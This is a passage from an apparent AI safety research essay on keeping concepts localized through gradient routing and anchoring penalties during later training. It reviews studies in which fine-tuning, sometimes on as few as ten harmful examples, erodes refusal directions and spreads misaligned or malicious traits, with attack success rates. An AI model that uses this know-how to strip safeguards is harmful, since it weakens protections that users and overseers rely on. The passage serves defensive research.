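GRAM provides two indirect clues. In the test with half the labels missing, the unlabeled batches updated every parameter, yet the core learned little about the specialist subjects. That is encouraging, but labeled batches kept arriving, so the masks could keep repairing the separation. The second clue is that the models whose core learned from every batch stayed fairly good at the specialist topics with the modules off, so modules without masks kept the topics only slightly separate. Those models had trained that way from the start, however, and a separation that had already formed might hold up better.

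The gridworld agent with its gate fixed at one half is a less encouraging case, because its experts lost specialization even while routing was still on.

### A frozen module can still stop working

Developers might try to avoid the problem by freezing the designated parameters and training only the rest. The module's weights would then stay the same, but their effect could still change, because a GRAM module receives hidden states from the shared network and its weights are fitted to the directions those states used during pretraining.

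If the hidden state for "diamond" turned by 60 degrees, as in the earlier example of drift, a frozen unit that reads the first entry would receive 1 instead of 2. Later training on text about diamonds with the module on would tend to keep the shared network using the old direction. Without such training, the network's hidden states could gradually drift away from those the module was trained to read, and the module might no longer help if a developer switched it on a year later.

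Freezing the module would also not stop the shared parameters from learning the concept. They would be the only parameters that could still learn anything new about the subject.

### What fine-tuning does to ordinary models

Without a direct test on a routed model, the best available guide is how fine-tuning changes networks in which nobody controlled where concepts formed. Early results looked reassuring. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash et al., 2024) studied how Llama-7B tracks which object is in which box. The original model and its fine-tuned versions mostly used the same components for this task, and fine-tuning made those components work better.

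In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges and colleagues (2024) followed circuits through pretraining in models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The general method for solving a task stayed the same over long stretches of training, but different attention heads could take over parts of it. An explanation of the method therefore remains valid, but a concept can move out of its designated head while the model goes on working in the same way.

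More recent work has found larger changes. Chen and colleagues, for example, traced circuits that shifted during fine-tuning. This doesn't directly contradict the result on boxes, because an old circuit may still work after fine-tuning while other components have come to share its task. The concept would then no longer be localized, but a researcher who checked only whether the old circuit works would miss the other components.

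MLP components were more stable in the same study. This slightly favors GRAM and NULLs, which place knowledge only in MLP units, over SGTM, which also designates attention heads.

Duan's results with frozen probes, described earlier, suggest the same thing. Dingeto's experiment is the closest parallel to lifting a mask, because the readability he had trained into his models soon faded once he removed the predictors that maintained it. Those predictors shaped how the network represented the content, whereas routing controls which parameters learn it, and a concept may be harder to dislodge from a block of parameters than from a direction. Still, his result shows that an imposed structure can fade quickly when it isn't needed to keep the ordinary loss low. Reinforcement learning may cause further drift, because changes in a system's behavior also change the data it learns from.

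### When tasks compete for a feature

Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, looked for attention heads whose removal would make a finished language model better at a task without further training. They tested each head separately on one set of questions, then tried combinations of up to three from the best ten, and measured the chosen combination on new questions.

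Removing certain heads helped in all 12 pairings of three 3-billion-parameter models with four tasks. Most gains were about one to three percentage points, but SmolLM3's arithmetic accuracy rose from 70.4 to 83.5 percent. These results compare each model with and without certain heads, not before and after fine-tuning, so they are not evidence about whether a localized concept stays in place.

Nguyen and colleagues' theory is more relevant here because it suggests how a concept's place could become unstable. They analyzed a simplified attention model that learns two tasks. In both, the model receives a feature U, which is either 1 or −1. It must ignore U in one task and add a·U to its answer in the other. They proved that training from small random weights can concentrate U in a particular attention head, even though nobody assigned it there.

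If a is 2 and the tasks are equally common, the best compromise is to add 1·U, which gives an average squared error of 1 on each task. Removing a head that carries only this feature would cut the error to 0 on the task that ignores U and raise it to 4 on the task that needs it.

If a developer then fine-tuned the model only on the task that ignores U, every step would push the coefficient from 1 toward 0. The feature would not move elsewhere, because it does not help reduce the new loss, so its known place would end up empty. Nguyen and colleagues did not study this case, but it follows from their setup. Something similar could happen to a goal-relevant concept. If an agent that seeks diamonds trained for a long time on tasks where attention to diamonds was a distraction, training might weaken the concept in the one place where the designers had put it.

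### An experiment that would settle the question

A direct test of whether later training moves knowledge from a module into the core would be fairly easy to design. A researcher could pretrain a GRAM model with a virology module, then give it ordinary instruction tuning and RLHF with the module on and the masks off. At regular checkpoints, the researcher would ablate the module in a copy of the model and measure how well the rest predicts virology. A filtered model would go through the same later training as a control, because instruction data may itself contain some virology. If the ablated copy improved at virology faster than the filtered model, knowledge would be moving from the module into the core.

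The researcher should also measure the complete model at each checkpoint. If the complete model got worse at virology while the ablated copy stayed the same, the module would be losing its knowledge or becoming less compatible with the core. A second GRAM model, trained with the masks still on, would show whether the masks make a difference at this stage.

Starting with the gridworld would take little compute when testing a concept closer to a goal, because its network is so small. After routing has separated the diamond and ghost experts, a researcher could continue training without the masks. At each checkpoint, they could remove the ghost expert and watch where the agent goes. If it began walking to ghosts again, the diamond expert would have learned to seek them too.

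## Penalties that hold representations near an earlier checkpoint

To keep a concept in place during further training, developers can save a checkpoint and penalize the network for moving away from it. The loss becomes

L = L_task + λ · D(current network, checkpoint)

where D is a measure of distance and λ sets the strength of this anchoring penalty. Researchers have measured the distance in parameters, in outputs and in hidden states, and each choice leaves the network free to move a concept in some other way.

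Most of these penalties come from research on continual learning, which trains a network on one task after another while trying to preserve its performance on earlier tasks. Localization is a different aim, because a network can retain what it learned even if the representations move.

### Penalties on parameters

The simplest penalty is L2-SP, where SP stands for "starting point." *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks* (2018) proposed it for fine-tuning image classifiers:

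L = L_task + α Σ (θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)² + β Σ φⱼ²

Here θᵢ⁰ is the value of parameter i in the checkpoint, and the φⱼ are the parameters of any new layers. The new parameters have no earlier value, so the penalty pulls them toward zero, as ordinary weight decay does to every parameter.

L2-SP charges the same price for moving any parameter, even though the old task may depend heavily on some and hardly at all on others. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the method of *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016), gives each parameter its own price:

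L = L_task + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where θᵢ* is the parameter's value after training on the old task. The Fisher weight Fᵢ measures how sensitive the network's predictions on the old task are to that parameter. To calculate it, a researcher runs old examples through the trained network, takes the derivative of the log-probability of each correct answer with respect to the parameter, squares the derivatives and averages them. Without the squares, positive and negative derivatives would nearly cancel at the end of training. If one parameter has derivatives of 3 and −3 on two examples, its weight is 9. If another has 0.1 and −0.1, its weight is 0.01, so moving it the same distance costs 900 times less. For one set of small photographs, *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) found 200 examples enough to estimate these weights.

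Fisher weights have a drawback for localization. Each MLP unit in the previous section contributes w·u to the output. The designated unit has w = u = 1, and an idle unit has w = 0.1 and u = 0. The derivative of w·u is u with respect to w, and w with respect to u. Fisher weights are proportional to the squares of these derivatives, so up to a common factor they are 1 and 1 for the designated unit, and 0 and 0.01 for the idle one. EWC therefore holds the designated unit firmly and leaves the idle unit almost free, so new learning about the same concept will tend to go into the idle unit. This helps the network retain the old task, since spare units can take on the new one, but it spreads the concept across more units.

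Results from image classification suggest that parameter penalties hurt accuracy most when the new task differs most from the old one. The 2018 paper found that L2-SP preserved features from the first round of training, and recommended it as the standard baseline for fine-tuning. Adding Fisher weights did not improve accuracy on the new task. *Non-binary deep transfer learning for image classification* (2021) confirmed that L2-SP helped on Caltech, a set of photographs of objects, but found that it did worse than ordinary weight decay on datasets chosen to be unlike ImageNet, the collection used for the first round of training.

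### The two-parameter network under a penalty

In the two-parameter network, whose output is a + b, weight decay slowly erased the gap between a = 1 and b = 0. Suppose the developer adds an L2-SP penalty that pulls the parameters back toward those values with a strength of 0.09. With a target of 1 and a weight decay of 0.01, they change at these rates:

da/dt = −(a + b − 1) − 0.01a − 0.09(a − 1)

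db/dt = −(a + b − 1) − 0.01b − 0.09b

Subtracting one line from the other gives

d(a − b)/dt = 0.09 − 0.1(a − b)

so the gap settles at 0.9 instead of 0. The parameters end at about a = 0.95 and b = 0.05, and ablating a leaves only 5 percent of the output.

The penalty works less well when the network has more to learn. If the target rises to 2, the output reaches 1.948, compared with 1.990 without the penalty. The gap between a and b is still 0.9, but a is now 1.42 and b is 0.52, so 27 percent of the output remains after ablation. The penalty applies equally to changes in either parameter, so they share the new learning equally. Raising the penalty's strength to 1 reduces b only to 0.34 and lowers the output to 1.66.

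A penalty on b alone does better. With a strength of 0.09, the network settles at a = 1.80 and b = 0.18, with an output of 1.98. This suggests that developers should hold the undesignated parameters in place and let the designated ones learn. In a real network, though, the undesignated parameters have to learn everything else, and a penalty on them would slow that learning.

### Penalties on outputs

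A developer can instead let the parameters move freely and penalize changes in what the network outputs. *Learning without Forgetting* (2016) does this for image classifiers. Its method first records the original network's outputs for the old tasks on each new image, then trains the network to keep producing them while it learns the new task. *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* (2026) writes the penalty as

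KL(softmax(z⁰/T) ‖ softmax(z/T))

where z⁰ and z are the scores that the old and new networks give to the possible answers. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q), is zero when two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they differ. The temperature T is usually 2. At a temperature of 1, scores of 4 and 0 become probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02. At 2 they become 0.88 and 0.12, so the less likely answer counts for more.

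Developers often use a similar penalty in reinforcement learning on language models. Training then maximizes

reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π and π₀ are the probabilities that the current model and the checkpoint give to possible outputs. Suppose the checkpoint would write "diamond" with probability 0.9 and "ghost" with probability 0.1, and the current model gives each 0.5. The divergence is

0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51

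and the change is worthwhile only if it raises the average reward by more than 0.51β.

Output penalties constrain only the network's outputs, so they don't prevent a rotation of its internal representations that the next layer cancels out. They also act only on the inputs used in the new training. *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022) notes that the new task's data may represent the old tasks poorly. If a model were fine-tuned on tax questions, for example, the penalty would do little to correct changes in its answers about diamonds.

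*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) tested a KL penalty on models fine-tuned with narrow harmful data, such as insecure code. Such training can make a model misbehave on unrelated questions too. The penalty was quite effective at preventing this, but the model learned poorly on an artificial arithmetic task that required behavior unlike the original model's. Kaczér and colleagues also cite Soligo and colleagues (2026), who found that very little training without the penalty was enough for the misbehavior to spread.

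### Penalties on hidden states

A penalty on hidden states can detect the rotation that an output penalty misses. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the checkpoint, runs each input through both networks and adds the squared distance between their hidden states to the loss:

L = L_task + λ‖h − h₀‖²

Kaczér and colleagues included a version of this penalty called LDIFS, which compares only every fifth layer to save memory. The unlearning method RMU uses a similar term to keep hidden states on retain data near those of a frozen copy of the model. Circuit breakers, a method for interrupting harmful answers, also keep hidden states for ordinary requests close to those of the original model.

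The drawback is that this penalty charges for every change in a hidden state, including those the new task requires. A developer who cares about only a few concepts can hold just their directions in place:

L = L_task + β · mean ‖P(h_t − h₀)‖²

Here h_t is the current hidden state, and P is a projection that keeps only the part of the difference along the tracked directions. If a hidden state has 4,096 dimensions and the developer tracks 10 directions, the penalty constrains 0.24 percent of the dimensions.

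Suppose "diamond" has the hidden state (2, 0) in the checkpoint, and the next layer reads the first entry. The table shows how each penalty responds to three changes that leave the output the same. The last column tracks only the first entry. Both β and λ are 1.

| Change | Penalty on parameters | On outputs | On the whole hidden state | On the first entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The concept turns by 60 degrees, and the next layer adjusts | Above 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
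| The second entry gains a copy, and the next layer reads only the copy | Above 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Other parameters take over computing the same hidden state | Above 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the penalty on parameters responds to all three, but it responds just as readily to changes unrelated to diamonds. The last row matters most for gradient routing, because a penalty on hidden states can keep a concept in a known direction while the computation behind it spreads beyond the designated parameters.

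Comparing average hidden states can also miss drift. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) measures how far fine-tuning moves a model's average hidden state, and reports that its training method usually moves it less than standard fine-tuning does. But the average would not change if the states for diamonds moved one way and those for ghosts moved equally far the other way. The subspace penalty avoids this problem by comparing the two networks input by input.

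### Keeping refusal in place during fine-tuning

The best tests of subspace penalties in language models concern refusal. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but later fine-tuning often weakens this behavior, even when the new data are harmless.

In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) tracked one direction in each layer, which they computed by subtracting the average hidden state on benign instructions from the average on malicious ones. Earlier research had shown that strengthening this direction makes a model refuse and removing it makes the model comply. When Du and colleagues fine-tuned three chat models on reasoning problems and ordinary dialogue, the direction drifted in all of them, most sharply in the first pass through the data.

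Their method, ProCon, penalizes changes in how far each token's hidden state extends along the original direction. If r is that direction, the penalty for one token in one layer is

|r·h_t − r·h₀|

The researchers tried a light penalty throughout training. They also tried a strong penalty in an extra first stage, followed by the usual ten passes without a penalty. The extra stage took about four passes through the data for the two Llama models and about sixteen for Qwen2, or roughly half as many when the data included safety examples. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of attacks that got past the model's refusals, followed by the model's accuracy on reasoning problems.

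| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 6.1 / 41.6 | 5.7 / 73.6 | 18.9 / 63.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.2 / 66.0 | 71.3 / 76.6 | 69.1 / 75.0 |
| Light penalty throughout | 28.8 / 66.2 | 62.7 / 76.4 | 36.3 / 74.8 |
| Strong penalty early, then none | 20.5 / 66.4 | 37.9 / 77.0 | 33.5 / 75.6 |
| Same, with 1,000 safety examples | 12.9 / 67.0 | 9.2 / 76.2 | 17.6 / 76.0 |

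The light penalty had little effect on accuracy, but it barely helped Llama 3. A strong penalty throughout training blocked more attacks but made the gain in reasoning smaller. The result in the last row is partly due to the safety examples, since adding them to ordinary fine-tuning reduced successful attacks on Llama 2 to 35.3 percent.

The early penalty is the most interesting case for stability because its benefit lasted through ten passes after the penalty was lifted. This seems to contradict Soligo and colleagues' finding that protection fades quickly. The difference may be that Du and colleagues used the same data before and after lifting the penalty, so the later training contained nothing new. When they added 100 harmful examples to the data, attacks on Llama 2 succeeded 39.8 percent of the time with the early penalty and 67.1 percent without it. These rates are based on a simple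 rule that counts an attack as successful unless the answer contains a phrase from a list of harmless phrases.

Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, tracked several refusal directions per layer and used the penalty ‖P(h̃ − h)‖². They froze the model and trained only small modules that edit its hidden states, so h is the state before an edit and h̃ the state after it. After fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 70.5 percent of the harmful requests in one standard test when trained with LoRA adapters and no penalty, compared with 0.85 percent when trained with RefusalGuard.

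RefusalGuard also lowered accuracy on school math problems to 67.0 percent, compared with 76.0 percent for the LoRA model. Asif and Amiri attribute this to restricting what the modules can change. That explanation is puzzling because the ten training examples were harmful requests and the penalty should have kept the model closer to its original state.

Because the model is frozen, its original refusal mechanism stays intact underneath the edits, which makes this an easier test than ordinary fine-tuning. The penalty also compares the hidden state only just before and just after each edit, so an edit in an early layer can avoid that layer's refusal directions and still change what later layers compute along their own refusal directions.

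Refusal is close to a goal-relevant concept because it determines what the model avoids doing, but these directions may represent a tendency to refuse more than a concept of harm. Asif and Amiri also scored whether answers showed awareness that a request was harmful. The LoRA model scored 0.89 out of 1 even though it complied with most requests, so it had apparently kept the concept of harm but stopped acting on it.

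### Limiting drift toward a preference

One study comes closer to a goal by penalizing movement toward an unwanted preference. A language model told to love owls can generate lists of numbers that never mention owls, and a second model fine-tuned on those numbers may come to prefer owls too. Malicious tendencies can spread in the same way. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, measure how far the second model has moved toward the trait from the probabilities it gives to a fixed set of answers. If this drift is δ, they add

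λ[max(0, δ − τ_high)² + max(0, τ_low − δ)²]

to the loss. Between the two thresholds, which Liu and colleagues call a corridor, the penalty is zero. With thresholds of −0.1 and 0.1, a drift of 0.05 costs nothing and a drift of 0.3 costs 0.04λ.

The corridor reduced malicious answers from 29.55 to 6.45 percent, with little loss of accuracy on the number task. It also consistently reduced the spread of animal preferences in the main tests on a Qwen model. These results are good evidence that a penalty can limit what a model comes to prefer, but they don't show localization, because the penalty depends only on the model's outputs and doesn't constrain where in the network a preference forms.

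### Choosing the direction before training

The penalties so far keep a concept wherever the checkpoint had it. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, choose the direction first and pull the concept toward it from the start of training. Their method rescales every hidden state to length 1. For labeled examples of the concept, it adds a loss of

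1 − h·v

where v is the chosen direction. This is 0 if the hidden state points along v and 0.5 if it is 60 degrees away. Another term keeps unrelated inputs from crowding together. For a concept that needs more than one direction, a variant penalizes only the part of the hidden state that lies outside a chosen set of dimensions.

The test used small autoencoders that compressed colors into four or five numbers, the first of which was assigned to "red". About 83 of the 96,064 training examples had a label for red, and some of those labels were wrong. After training, removing the red component from the hidden states raised the error on red from 0 to 0.28, a little worse than if the network had answered with gray. Errors on lime, purple and gray stayed at zero.

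Deleting the weights for the first dimension was less precise. It damaged cyan as much as red, because the network had put cyan, the opposite of red, at the other end of the same axis. Fraser and Wielopolski then added a loss that pushed all colors out of the first dimension, while the labels still pulled red into it. In the new network, deletion removed red and left cyan intact. A designer who reserves a direction for "diamond" would similarly need to keep other concepts off its negative side.

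These results come from the most selective of the best models from 60 training runs, and the results of deletion varied considerably between runs. Colors are also an unusually easy case because people agree on how similar any two are. The method has since put red in a chosen direction in a small transformer trained on a toy language of color mixing, with little change in accuracy. Manifund's *Concept-anchored representation engineering for alignment*, a funding page for the project, lists work on deception and harmfulness in language models as a later stage.

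A direction chosen in advance would simplify continued training, because developers could keep using the same v without storing a frozen copy of the earlier checkpoint. The autoencoder experiments did not include a second round of training, so they don't show whether red would stay in place after the anchor loss was removed.

### Whether the network still uses the direction

A penalty can keep a concept readable in its old direction after the network has stopped using that direction. In the second row of the earlier table, the first entry still holds "diamond" at full strength and the subspace penalty is zero, but the next layer uses a copy in the second entry. A probe on the first entry would not detect this change.

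*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) studied models that add numbers digit by digit. Probes for the carried digit remained about as accurate after further training, but changing the hidden state along the probes' directions did not change the carry correctly. Liu and colleagues describe an earlier method, BLOCK-EM, that penalized changes in features selected for their causal effect on misbehavior. It suppressed the misbehavior for a while, but the misbehavior later returned in a way consistent with the network having found another way to produce it. Choosing directions by their causal effect may therefore not be enough if training continues.

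This is still better than choosing directions by how well they work as probes. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared directions for truthfulness and sentiment. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for detecting the concept was not the best for changing the model's behavior. Steering worked better with directions close to the difference between the two classes' averages. Du and colleagues found their refusal direction by taking this difference.

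*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) offers another way to choose a direction. It finds the directions in which changing the hidden state most affects later layers, then fits a probe using only those directions. With 128 directions, the probe's median accuracy fell from 93.8 to 90.4 percent, but steering improved substantially. Anchoring such a probe's direction would therefore protect a direction that has more effect on the network's behavior, though the probe would be slightly less accurate.

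Developers also need to repeat a causal test at later checkpoints. In the example, setting the first entry to zero in the original network lowers the output from 2 to 0. If the next layer later relies equally on both entries, the output falls only to 1. If it uses only the copy, the output stays at 2. The size of the drop shows how much the network still depends on the anchored direction.

A test of a goal-relevant concept should measure what the system pursues. In the gridworld, a researcher could anchor the direction for the diamond's position, continue training, and then run the activation-copying test proposed earlier. None of the studies above included a test like this on an agent with a recognizable goal.

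### Anchoring a crude concept

An early checkpoint may contain a poor version of a concept, and a penalty can preserve its mistakes. Suppose a network represents a diamond with strength 2 and a piece of cut glass with strength 1.8, and treats anything above 1.5 as a diamond. Later training teaches it that glass should have strength 0. If z is the strength for glass, the combined loss is

½z² + ½β(z − 1.8)²

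which is lowest at z = 1.8β/(1 + β). With β = 1, the strength falls to 0.9, and the network stops mistaking glass for diamonds. With β = 9, it falls only to 1.62, and the mistake remains.

Re-anchoring on a schedule would let the concept improve. At chosen points in training, the developer would replace the old checkpoint with the current one, and the penalty would then protect the corrected response to glass. But small movements can add up. If the concept turned by 10 degrees in the same plane before each of six replacements, it would end up 60 degrees from its starting direction, and the original probe would return half its original score.

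The developer can solve part of this problem by updating what the concept responds to while keeping its direction fixed. The frozen copy supplies new values of h₀, while P stays the same. Fraser and Wielopolski's loss already works somewhat like this, since labels determine which examples belong at v. A developer could relabel glass without moving the concept of a diamond. But someone still has to decide whether a change is a correction. A penalty cannot distinguish an agent that has learned to exclude glass from one that has started to exclude small diamonds, although only the second has departed from what its designers wanted.

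Some evidence also suggests that updating the direction itself is difficult. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) describes an attempt to recalculate a refusal direction during fine-tuning. The direction had to pass two tests: adding it had to make the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it had to make the model answer harmful ones. Directions recalculated during training were very unstable and seldom passed both tests, so the researchers calculated one beforehand and kept it. The recalculation method updated the direction continually and was not an anchoring penalty. Re-anchoring only at a few checkpoints, and only after the new direction passes both tests, might work better, but none of these studies tried it.
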